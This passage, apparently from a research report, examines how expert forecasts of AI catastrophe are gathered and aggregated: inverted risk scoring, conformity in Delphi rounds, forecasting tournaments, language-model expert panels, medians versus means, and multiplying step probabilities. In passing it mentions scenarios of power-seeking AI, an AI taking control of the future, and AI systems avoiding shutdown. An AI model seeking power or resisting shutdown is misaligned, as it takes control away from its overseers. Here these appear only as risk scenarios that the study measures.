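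Inverted scoring would also hide one of the study's main findings. Kilian and colleagues were surprised by how likely respondents thought power-seeking was, given its potential impact, but this method counts that high likelihood against power-seeking.

The method would even split up "Emergence", which combines a fast takeoff within 20 years with an arms race and power-seeking AI. The fast takeoff and the 20-year timeline gain from inversion, while the arms race and power-seeking AI lose. A team that selected conditions by inverted score would therefore keep the fast takeoff and might drop the arms race that helped cause it.

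The two products in each row of the table add up to the impact, since

impact × likelihood + impact × (1 − likelihood) = impact.

For a very unlikely scenario, the first product is close to zero, so the inverted score is almost the same as the impact alone. This matters most with real probabilities, rather than rough plausibility scores like Kilian's. If two scenarios would each kill a million people, and one has a probability of 1% and the other 0.01%, their expected losses are 10,000 and 100 deaths. Their inverted scores are 990,000 and 999,900, which differ by only about 1% and rank the less dangerous scenario first. An impossible scenario with the same impact would rank higher still, with a score of 1,000,000.

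A finer likelihood scale would not stop inverted scoring from giving less likely risks higher scores. On Krisper's logarithmic scale, a probability of 0.05% scores 2 and one of 0.005% scores 1. Inversion changes these scores to 4 and 5, so the scale separates the two risks but gives the higher score to the one that is ten times less likely.

### Finding neglected scenarios more simply

Inverted scoring can still help someone choose what to study. Suppose a government team has already examined the scenarios with the highest ordinary scores and has time for a few more. If the team sorted the rest by inverted score, severe outcomes that had ranked low would move up, and the team could discard the irrelevant ones by hand. Kilian and colleagues argue that leaders should challenge their assumptions if an extreme AI scenario has any chance of happening, and a few weeks of study is a modest response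 to a small chance. The team could not use the inverted score to judge how dangerous a scenario is, or which of two is worse.

A separate list of high-impact, low-likelihood scenarios also brings unlikely scenarios back, with less confusion. For example, the team could list every condition with an impact of at least 0.70 and a likelihood below 0.50. From the table, this selects a fast takeoff and advanced AI within 20 years. It also selects advanced AI developed by a single laboratory or government programme, which respondents gave an impact of 0.75 and a likelihood of 0.38. It leaves out low-capability AI, and the arms race stays at the top of the main ranking.

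The cut-offs are arbitrary, so the team should also look at near misses. AGI, with an impact of 0.74 and a likelihood of 0.51, would narrowly miss the list. A list like this also has the limits of its likelihood scale, such as the width of Kilian's lowest band.

Some organisations already treat severe outcomes separately. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* proposes sending any failure in the top two severity levels to a human reviewer, alongside the ordinary ranking. Such a rule needs a high threshold, because if it catches too many minor problems, reviewers will have less time for the serious ones.

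Another simple method is to report the share of experts who chose the top category. In the panel where nine experts rated a catastrophe's likelihood as 1 and one rated it as 5, this share is 10%. It would fall to zero if the tenth expert agreed with the others, whereas the inverted mean would rise. The same method works for severity ratings, where it would help identify a risk that most people consider moderate and a few consider catastrophic.

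When experts spread points over several levels of harm, the corresponding figure is the average number of points on the top level. MIT FutureTech publishes this average for each risk in the study by Saeri and colleagues. This average distinguishes panel A (5%) from panel B (20%), but it is an average probability of catastrophe, not a share of experts.

Top-category shares are unreliable in small panels. If 5% of all the experts in a field would give a scenario the top rating, a random panel of 29, the size of the European governance survey, has about a 23% chance (0.95²⁹) of including none of them. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163, so the chance would range from about 17% down to about 0.02%. A share of zero in a small panel is therefore weak evidence that nobody in the field is worried.

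The opposite error is just as easy to make. In a panel of 29, one person who misreads the scale adds 3.4 percentage points to the top category. A high share in that category is a good reason to ask the experts who chose it what they had in mind. Whether the scenario deserves more work should depend on their answers.

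## Do Delphi rounds push out the minority who expect disaster?

A Delphi study lets experts revise their answers over several rounds, after seeing what the rest of the panel answered and why. An expert with an unusually high estimate gets a chance to explain it, which most surveys don't offer. But the expert is also reminded in every round that few others agree. Experiments show that people tend to move towards the group's answer even when the organisers made it up. When researchers brought together people who strongly disagreed about AI risk, however, neither side moved much.

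### How a Delphi study works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) say it aims for "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts. According to FactorDaily's *Making a risky decision without data to guide you?*, their panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. The experts had to estimate how many 20-kiloton atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions output to a quarter of its level at the time.

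A typical study has four steps:

1. Each expert answers alone, often with written reasons.
2. The organisers summarise the answers and reasons without naming anyone.
3. Experts whose answers are far from the rest explain or reconsider them.
4. Everyone answers again, and the organisers repeat the process until they have enough agreement or run out of rounds.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a four-questionnaire version of Delphi in which "far from the rest" means outside the interquartile range, the middle half of the answers.

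This rule makes dissenters do more work than the majority. In the panel where nine experts say 0.1% and one says 50%, the middle half of the answers are all 0.1%, so only the tenth expert has to write a defence. That is useful if the tenth expert knows something the others don't. But nobody asks the other nine to justify 0.1%, and the tenth can avoid the extra work by giving a lower number.

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that when answers are widely spread in the first Delphi round, the spread usually shrinks in each later round.

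### Why answers converge

It can be hard to tell why someone in a Delphi group changed their estimate. Brockhoff (1975) ran Delphi groups with bank employees in Kiel, Germany. In one group, seven people estimated how many billion Deutschmarks' worth of fixed-interest securities German banks had bought in 1972. They answered 21.5, 35, 40, 45, 48, 50 and 50. They then saw the median, 45, and a single comment from a colleague that 1972 had been an especially good year for selling securities. In the second round, the person who had answered 21.5 changed their estimate to about 40.

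The comment was a good reason to raise a low estimate, so this person may have learned from it. But they may also have been uncomfortable being so far below everyone else. The median was 45 in both rounds, so it did not show that the lowest estimate had almost doubled.

Answers can also converge because dissenters stop taking part. The final figures may look the same whether participants learned from each other, conformed or dropped out, but convergence makes the figures more trustworthy only if it came from learning.

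### Experiments with false feedback

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer (1975), in *Experiments in Delphi Methodology*, separated conformity from learning by showing a panel a false result. In a university class, 21 participants rated the importance of nine goals for a transport project on a nine-point scale. After the first round, the organisers altered the chart of answers for the goal of keeping costs low, so that the average appeared well below its true value. They gave no reasons with the chart, so participants could learn from it only what the others supposedly thought.

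Several participants lowered their ratings towards the false average. When they saw the group's real answers in the next round, the ratings largely returned to where they had started. A small effect remained, with a mean rating of 6.14 in the first round and 5.86 in the fourth.

On the other goals, the further participants were from the most common rating, the more likely they were to move towards it. This fits the idea that a small minority feels the strongest pull, but chance explains part of it. People who answer somewhat at random tend to follow an extreme answer with a less extreme one, and about 15% of those who had already chosen the most common rating also moved.

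The participants who conformed most were among the least happy with the exercise. Scheibe and colleagues suspected that anonymity had encouraged some people to "capitulate, but only on paper", and warned that these people might later return to their original views. They also thought their own procedure had made conformity worse, because the first three rounds took place in one two-hour session and the feedback was mostly charts.

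Ratings of transport goals have no correct answer, so a participant who moves may just be willing to compromise. In *Investigating expert bias toward statistical group feedback in the Delphi Technique*, Tolon (2005) asked participants to estimate the areas of irregular shapes, which do have correct answers, and then showed them a deceptive group answer. Most tended to move towards it, though they had more than enough mathematical training for the task. *The statistical manipulation of Delphi statements* describes similar studies with groups of officers, in which organisers used false statistics to steer panels to a chosen value. The organisers largely succeeded, and extra rounds made them more successful.

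These experiments show that seeing an average can change people's answers even when no argument comes with it. But none of them concerned rare catastrophes, and they don't show how far a real average would shift the answer of an AI researcher who has thought about the subject for years.

Changing an answer is also often right. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, asked two groups 20 general-knowledge questions and let them revise their answers after feedback. When the feedback included a relevant fact as well as the median and quartiles, participants changed more answers and became significantly more accurate. Showing them individual percentiles instead of just the median and quartiles did not help.

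A panel can also become more certain faster than it becomes more accurate. Scheibe and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Dalkey's team that forcing agreement too quickly can increase the average error relative to the spread of answers. Suppose the average error falls from 10 points to 8 over several rounds, while the spread falls from 20 to 5. The panel is slightly more accurate but looks four times as certain. This can be a serious loss when the question is about a rare catastrophe, because the estimates that disappeared may be the high ones.

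Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" in *Delphi Assessment*, a report published by RAND, which had developed the method. He wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires, except perhaps for generating ideas informally.

### Stopping without forcing agreement

Organisers often end a Delphi study once enough answers fall within a chosen range. This gives them a reason to keep going until dissenters give in. Scheibe and colleagues proposed stopping when the distribution of answers stops changing, whether or not the panel agrees. They measured the change between two rounds as

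change = (sum of the differences in the number of people choosing each rating) / (2 × number of participants).

The formula counts every difference as positive, and it includes the 2 because each person who moves is counted twice, once in the rating they leave and once in the rating they join. For one of the transport goals, the differences between the first two rounds added up to 12, a change of 12 / (2 × 21), or 28.6%. Between the second and third rounds they added up to 4, a change of 9.5%. Scheibe and colleagues treated any change below 15% as stable, because about that much movement seemed to be noise.

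Under this rule, a panel split between 1s and 9s can finish split, and the organisers can report both camps. But the rule would not protect a single dissenter. If nine experts rate a catastrophe's likelihood as 1 and the tenth changes from 5 to 1, the differences add up to 2 and the change is 2 / (2 × 10), or 10%. The panel would count as stable even though its only dissenter had just joined the majority.

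Hsu and Sandford, in *The Delphi Technique*, distinguish conventional Delphi, which aims for consensus, from policy Delphi, which does not. A policy Delphi on AI risk could present the strongest argument for a 0.1% risk beside the strongest argument for a 50% risk. It would not give policymakers a single number to use, but its organisers would not need a dissenting expert to change an answer.

### What happened to 272 AI experts

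The AI risk study by Saeri and colleagues was a three-round Delphi that gave experts much richer feedback than a chart with an average. They saw histograms of the panel's answers, other experts' anonymous comments, and summaries of those comments. One AI-generated summary, on AI systems that pursue their own goals, included both some experts' fear of attacks on critical infrastructure and others' view that AI has no goals of its own. The rounds were about a month apart, which gave the experts time to think.

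The survey form filled in each expert's earlier answers automatically, so anyone who didn't edit an answer kept it. This probably kept experts in the minority from drifting towards the average out of convenience, but it may also have made experts slower to respond to good arguments. The supplement shows feedback on vulnerability from rounds 2 and 3, but describes feedback on severity only for round 3. So experts may have had just one chance to revise their severity estimates after seeing the panel's.

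Saeri and colleagues declared a consensus when at least 90% of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. (The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%.) They applied this rule to ratings of who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for them, but not to severity. Leaving out severity was sensible, because the rule can hide a worried minority. If nine experts rated a catastrophe's likelihood as 1 and a tenth rated it as 5, 90% of the ratings would be on the median and the result would count as a consensus.

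After three rounds, the experts still "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give catastrophic outcomes. This is evidence that the Delphi rounds did not remove everyone who expected disaster, since that should have left the panel in closer agreement about catastrophe. However, the disagreement might have been even larger in the first round. A better test would compare the points that the same experts gave to "catastrophic" in the first and last rounds. The main results give only one set of figures for each scenario, so a researcher would have to look for the answer in the study's public data.

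Delphi rounds could press a minority towards pessimism as well as optimism. Of the vulnerability ratings for particular groups and risks, 81% reached consensus where the median was 5, the highest possible, compared with only 14% where it was 3. The experts could evidently agree on an extreme answer, and a Delphi panel converges on its own centre, wherever that is on the scale. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. In a panel like that, the rounds might put more pressure on the people who are not worried.

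Dropouts could also have changed the results. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds and 58 did not. Suppose that all 272 initially gave a risk an average catastrophe probability of 20%, and that the 58 who later left had averaged 40%. The average among the other 214 would be

(272 × 20% − 58 × 40%) / 214 = 14.6%,

although nobody had changed an answer. If the 58 had averaged 0%, the average would instead rise to 25.4%. These are invented figures, and nothing in the main results shows whether the people who left were more or less worried than those who stayed.

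The study may have avoided this problem by keeping dropouts' answers. The number of raters reported for each risk matches the number who claimed the relevant expertise among all 272 experts, not just the 214 who finished. Organisers can also check whether their methods make people drop out. *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features* (Meijering and Tobi, 2016) compared two kinds of feedback in a real Delphi study and recorded the dropout rate as well as changes of opinion.

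### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions, and 89 experts. Participants made their own forecasts and then worked in teams through a four-stage process, with prizes for good written reasons. At the end, the AI experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

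The Forecasting Research Institute then looked more closely at the disagreement in an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. Its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which ran in April and May 2023 with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks they read background material, discussed it online and by video call, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

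The institute asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group's median | 25% | 20% |
| Difference in percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
| Difference in log-odds | 5.81 | 5.34 |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only 8% in log-odds. Even the smaller figure overstates the effect of the discussion, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

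Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. The institute found deeper differences. Sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group trusted such arguments more, and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

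The participants also did not expect events before 2030 to resolve much of their disagreement. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would judge AI systems capable of acting autonomously, for example by avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points.

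Part of the disagreement did depend on which outcomes and what period the question covered. When the institute asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. A survey that asked only about existential catastrophe by 2100 would exaggerate how much the two groups differ in their general view of AI.

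The project shows that people with firm views on AI risk can discuss them for weeks without converging. It is weaker evidence about a lone dissenter in a ten-person Delphi panel, because the institute chose participants who disagreed strongly, and each had ten others on the same side.

These participants also seemed to care what their peers thought. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The institute thinks the more likely explanation is that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, but it acknowledges that they might also defer to their peers.

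### Paying forecasters to predict each other

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions about dates after 2030, because waiting until dates as distant as 2100 to score forecasts was impractical. Hadshar explains the method in an article written with the Forecasting Research Institute. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Those who predicted the others' forecasts most accurately scored highest.

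Scoring experts on how well they predict the others' answers need not pull their own forecasts towards the centre, because the two answers are separate. An expert who believes the risk is 50% can submit that figure and still get a top score by correctly predicting that the others will say 0.1%. If the rule instead scored personal forecasts by their distance from the group's median, the same expert would lose more points the further they moved from 0.1%, and their best strategy would be to hide their dissent.

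An analyst who uses the scores to decide whom to trust could still exclude high estimates later. In both groups, participants with higher reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates of catastrophic and extinction risk. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 12%. Relying only on the top-scoring fifth of experts would lower that median to 3%, although this group had only five people and no event had yet shown that they were right.

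Hadshar reports some evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also make more accurate short-range forecasts. If the same is true over decades, these forecasters' lower estimates deserve more weight. But familiarity may explain part of the pattern. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. People whose own estimates are close to the centre may also predict it more easily, if they assume that others think as they do.

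### Panels of language models

Lorenz and Fritz replaced the human experts in a Delphi study with language models. Each panel had five "personas", such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all played by the same model. A model also acted as organiser and summarised the answers and reasons between rounds. The researchers could read the models' reasoning, so they could see why a dissenter changed its estimate.

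In one case, the panels estimated the average ransom from a successful ransomware attack. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay, but its wording was ambiguous. Four of the five personas played by Claude Opus 4.1, a model from 2025, multiplied the two figures and started from the result, about $165,000. The fifth used the intended reading and answered $575,000.

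The feedback included the mean, $254,000, and a note that one expert's estimate was notably higher. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." It had received no argument that its reading of the question was wrong. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, all five personas started within 6% of $550,000. The earlier rounds had brought the panel closer together by removing the only answer to the question as intended.

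With GPT-5.1, another model from 2025, four of the five personas also started from $165,000, but the fifth kept its high estimate after the feedback. That persona correctly guessed that the others were confusing the size of the ransom with the chance that a victim pays. A lone dissenter can therefore keep a high estimate through a Delphi round, but may need to work out why everyone else disagrees.

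More generally, feedback in the ransomware study removed most of the difference between personas but little of the difference between models. Personas played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question before feedback and 0.5 after. The same persona played by different models differed by 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. When five personas agree, it may therefore be mostly because the same model plays them all.

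Human experts also converged. By Lorenz and Fritz's measure, the spread among humans who answered the same ransomware questions fell from 0.73 to 0.55 between rounds, while the Opus panel's fell from 0.49 to 0.19. But the humans mentioned the panel's average or feedback in only 0.6% of their written reasons, compared with about half for Opus. Written reasons may therefore be a poor guide to how much a human panel conformed.

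Lorenz and Fritz found that model panels predicted AI systems' scores on cybersecurity tests with average errors of about 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model and test. The panels made only one round of predictions, so the study doesn't show that feedback improves accuracy. The tests also had known results and involved no rare disasters.

Using only one model can leave out a high estimate before any discussion starts. For the most capable AI system in the ransomware study, the panels estimated how many criminal groups would be active. The final medians were 27 for GPT-5.1, 30 for the human experts and 175 for Opus. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the differences between models are better signs of uncertainty than the spread in a panel's final answers.

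## How much do AI risk figures depend on taking the median?

AI risk surveys often combine experts' final answers by taking the median. Suppose ten experts estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe as 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50%. The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, at 1.5%. The mean is 9.4%, about six times as high.

If the most worried expert moved from 50% to 99%, the mean would rise to 14.3% and the median would stay at 1.5%. If the four most worried experts all moved to 99%, the mean would rise to 40% and the median would still be 1.5%. The median stays the same because it depends on how many experts are on each side of the middle, not on how far away they are.

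The mean has the opposite weakness, because low answers barely affect it. If the four least worried experts changed their answers to zero, the mean would fall only from 9.4% to 9.3%. The median is most sensitive to answers near the middle. If the expert who said 2% moved to 5%, the median would double to 3%, but the mean would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

The mean is higher than the median because a probability cannot be lower than zero. In this panel, an answer can be at most 1.5 points below the median but up to 98.5 points above it, so low answers cannot offset a very high one. The answers of 25% and 50% make up 80% of the sum of all ten answers, and seven of the ten experts were below the mean.

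The gap between the mean and the median can disappear when answers centre on 50%, because they have equal room to spread in both directions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for AI-caused extinction or severe disempowerment, with a median between 40% and 60%. But a matching mean and median don't show that people agree. If half the audience had said 10% and the other half 90%, both would still be 50%.

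### What AI researchers answered in 2023

The 5% median from the 2023 survey is one of several figures that Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported. They surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those they contacted. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause or the period:

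| Cause and period | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are roughly two to three times the medians. In the last column, the middle half of answers to the first question spans 19 points. Since no answer can be below zero, the top of that range must be at least 19%. So at least a quarter of the people who answered that question gave a probability of 19% or more, nearly four times the median.

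Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how good or bad high-level machine intelligence would be for humanity in the long run. They defined this as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100% among several kinds of outcome. The median probability for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. But 38% of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave them at least 25%.

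When respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, the median for the worst outcome was the same as for the question about future AI advances, but the mean was only 9% instead of 16.2%. Having to make the answers add up to 100% may have led some people to give the worst outcome a lower probability. If so, the format of the question affected the highest answers more than the middle ones, which is a point in favour of the median.

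However, wording can move the median too. A catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI is also one caused by AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two, yet its median was twice as high. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because the groups answering the two questions were large and random, and their means differ by about 2.7 standard errors. The doubling may still exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and a median can then jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change.

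A median can also stay the same while concern falls. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median probability of extremely bad outcomes did not change, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Some of the decline may be due to who took part, because the 2022 survey covered only two of the six conferences and journals.

### The case for the median

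AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the 5% median as a headline figure in its *FAQ*. It mainly argues that the figure does not depend on worried people being more willing to take part. Among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. AI Impacts adds that if the least concerned 5% of people had left before the end and another 5% had skipped the question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

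The mean is easier to distort in this way. Suppose that 5% of the people who answered the question about future AI advances took part only because they were very worried, and that their answers averaged 90%. Without them, the mean would fall from 16.2% to

(16.2% − 0.05 × 90%) / 0.95 = 12.3%.

Another worry is that people write 1% when they mean something far smaller. AI Impacts replies that this would make no difference to the median and almost none to the mean. That is right for a survey with a median of 5%, but a median near 1% is reliable only if the experts can tell small probabilities apart. If both experts who said 1% in the panel of ten really meant 0.001%, the median would fall by 30%, from 1.5% to 1.05%, while the mean would fall only from 9.4% to 9.2%.

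The best figure also depends on the purpose of the survey. AI Impacts says its results matter partly because they disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk. The share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more is more direct evidence against that belief than the median is.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon". Other recent reports give shares of respondents. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that three-quarters of one group of forecasters gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, so the group's median must be above 10%. But no one could infer from a median of 5% that 38% of researchers gave at least 10%.

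The share of respondents who give an answer is less useful if the question isn't about probability. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. A researcher might hold that view because they put the risk at 5% or because they put it at 50%.

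### Forecasts from one in a million to 37%

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or reduce the population below 5,000, by 2100. According to Hadshar, the median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters and 3% among 29 AI experts. But the middle 90% of participants' answers, excluding seven answers of exactly zero, ranged from below one in a million to 37%.

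With answers like these, a mean would mostly reflect the views of a few people. The highest 5% of answers alone would add at least 0.05 × 37%, or 1.85 percentage points, to the mean, which is nearly five times the superforecasters' median. Whether someone answered one in a million or one in ten thousand would hardly affect the mean, although those answers differ by a factor of 100. This is a good reason to report a median for such a group, but not a good reason to report only the median.

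Medians of small groups can also change noticeably when a few people are missing. Some participants did not answer a follow-up survey. Among the 78 superforecasters who did, the median of the original forecasts was 0.225%, compared with 0.38% for the full group. Among the 21 AI experts who did, it was 2%, compared with 3% for the full group.

### When the choice of people matters more

In February 2026, organisers surveyed attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. Among the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34.1%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%, and nine people gave at least 70%.

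The mean is only about 1.4 times the median here, so the choice between them matters less than it did in the 2023 survey. Who was surveyed matters more, since the lowest answer from any of the 59 leaders equals the median answer of AI researchers in 2023. This gap is unsurprising because people who attend a meeting about existential risk have usually already decided that the risk deserves attention. The questions also differed slightly, and AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys.

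The apparent gap between the leaders' and researchers' estimates depends on which averages are compared. The leaders' median is five times the 5% that researchers gave for future AI advances, but their mean is only about twice the researchers' mean, because a minority of researchers gave high estimates that raise the mean more than the median. Comparing the researchers' median with the leaders' mean would make the difference almost sevenfold, partly because medians and means measure different things.

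### Rival scenarios that look equally likely

Averages can also hide disagreement about what kind of catastrophe to expect. In 2021, a survey asked 75 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In one scenario, taken from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a powerful AI system with the wrong goals takes control of the future.

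The five scenarios had similar medians, between 10% and 12.5%, and similar means, between 15% and 18%. Yet most respondents thought some scenarios were more likely than others, and they disagreed about which ones. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more, and 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that the respondents had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Every option would then have a mean of about 17% and a median of zero. A reader could infer from the means that nobody had a preference, and from the medians that every option was impossible, even though each respondent was sure of one answer. The real respondents were less divided. Their answers differed from the mean by 9 to 18 percentage points, depending on the option, compared with about 28 points in the extreme case.

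Each respondent's probabilities had to add up to 100%, but the medians added up to less. The median was 20% for "Other" and at most 12.5% for each of the remaining five scenarios, so the six medians added up to at most 82.5%. Means would add up to 100%, because every respondent's probabilities do.

Something similar may have happened in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 as 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear weapons, 0.012% from biological causes and 0.0043% from causes unrelated to humans. These add up to 0.47%, but the median was 1% when the organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause. Some participants may have had other causes in mind, but even if none did, the medians for individual causes need not add up to the median for the total risk. If three forecasters each saw a 1% risk from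 a different source and none from the others, the median for each source would be zero, while the median for the total risk would be 1%.

### When analysts divide a risk into steps

Many estimates of AI risk multiply the probabilities of several steps. Hadshar describes one such estimate, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for the period up to 2070. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would become possible and affordable, and then an 80% chance of strong incentives to use it. He gave a 40% chance that systems that don't seek power would be much harder to build than ones that do but are still attractive to use, and then a 65% chance that some systems would seek power in ways that caused more than $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the four gives about 14%.

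One person can simply multiply their estimates for each step, but a panel has to decide whether to combine the experts' answers before or after multiplying. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and three experts estimate the chance of the first and the chance of the second if the first has happened. One expert gives 0.9 for both steps, and the other two give 0.1 for both.

| Method | Calculation | Probability of catastrophe |
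|---|---|---|
| Multiply the medians | 0.1 × 0.1 | 1% |
| Multiply the means | 0.367 × 0.367 | 13% |
| Multiply each expert's answers, then take the mean | (0.81 + 0.01 + 0.01) / 3 | 28% |

The worried expert gives the catastrophe an 81% chance. Multiplying the medians discards this expert's answers at both steps. Multiplying the means includes them but averages each step separately, so the expert's high answer for one step is partly multiplied by the other experts' low answers for the next. Only the last method combines the three experts' own estimates of the catastrophe, which are 81%, 1% and 1%.

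The difference grows quickly with the number of steps. If there were five steps and each expert repeated the same answer for all of them, multiplying the medians would give 0.001%, multiplying the means 0.7%, and averaging the experts' own products 19.7%. The highest figure is almost 20,000 times the lowest, although all three come from the same answers.

Keeping each expert's answers together ensures that the experts would recognise the figures being pooled as their own, but it does not by itself preserve a minority's high estimate. In the two-step example, the median of the experts' own products would still be 1%.

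Multiplying medians can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose one expert gives both steps a 90% probability, another gives them 90% and 10%, and a third gives them 10% and 90%. Both steps have a median of 90%, so multiplying the medians gives 81%. But the experts' own estimates of the catastrophe are 81%, 9% and 9%, with a mean of 33% and a median of 9%. Two of the three experts think one of the steps will probably fail, but they disagree about which one, so each step gets only one low estimate, which doesn't change its median.

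### Models of AI-enabled cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* shows how a real project dealt with this problem. Published in December 2025, it models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model estimates annual damage by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of several steps, such as gaining access to a network and moving through it.

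Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors in one of the models, which covered ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The researchers then fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers for each factor and ran a simulation. Each run picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplied the values. After many runs, the results formed an equally weighted mixture of the nine experts' views of the total damage.

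This corresponds to the 28% in the two-step example, because an expert's high estimates for several factors stay together. The researchers considered it "statistically unsound" to combine the experts' best guesses directly. A best guess is usually the single most likely value, and multiplying such values does not give the most likely, median or mean total.

The main charts show mean damage relative to a world without useful AI, with bars for the middle half of the simulated results. The median appears mainly in a comparison of tails, where it puts different distributions on a common scale. For the human experts' ransomware estimates, the mean lies above the middle half, so at least three-quarters of the simulated results were lower than the published mean. A chart of medians would have made the risk look much smaller. The bars leave out the highest quarter of results, which pulls the mean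 up, but other charts show the full distributions.

The mean is especially sensitive to extreme estimates when experts estimate quantities that have no upper limit. If eight of nine experts expect an attack to cost $1 million and the ninth expects $1 billion, the mean is about $112 million and the median is $1 million. When nine experts estimate a probability, one of them can raise the mean by at most about 11 percentage points. In the ransomware study, the experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI was a third of the value without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the figure they had been given.

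The other eight models relied on five cybersecurity experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from 2025. In some of these models, current AI appeared to reduce the damage from attacks. The researchers traced this partly to the simulated experts' ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those for a world without AI. Shortening a distribution's long upper tail lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same.

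The formula that the researchers used for quantities shows the size of this effect:

mean = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) / 6.

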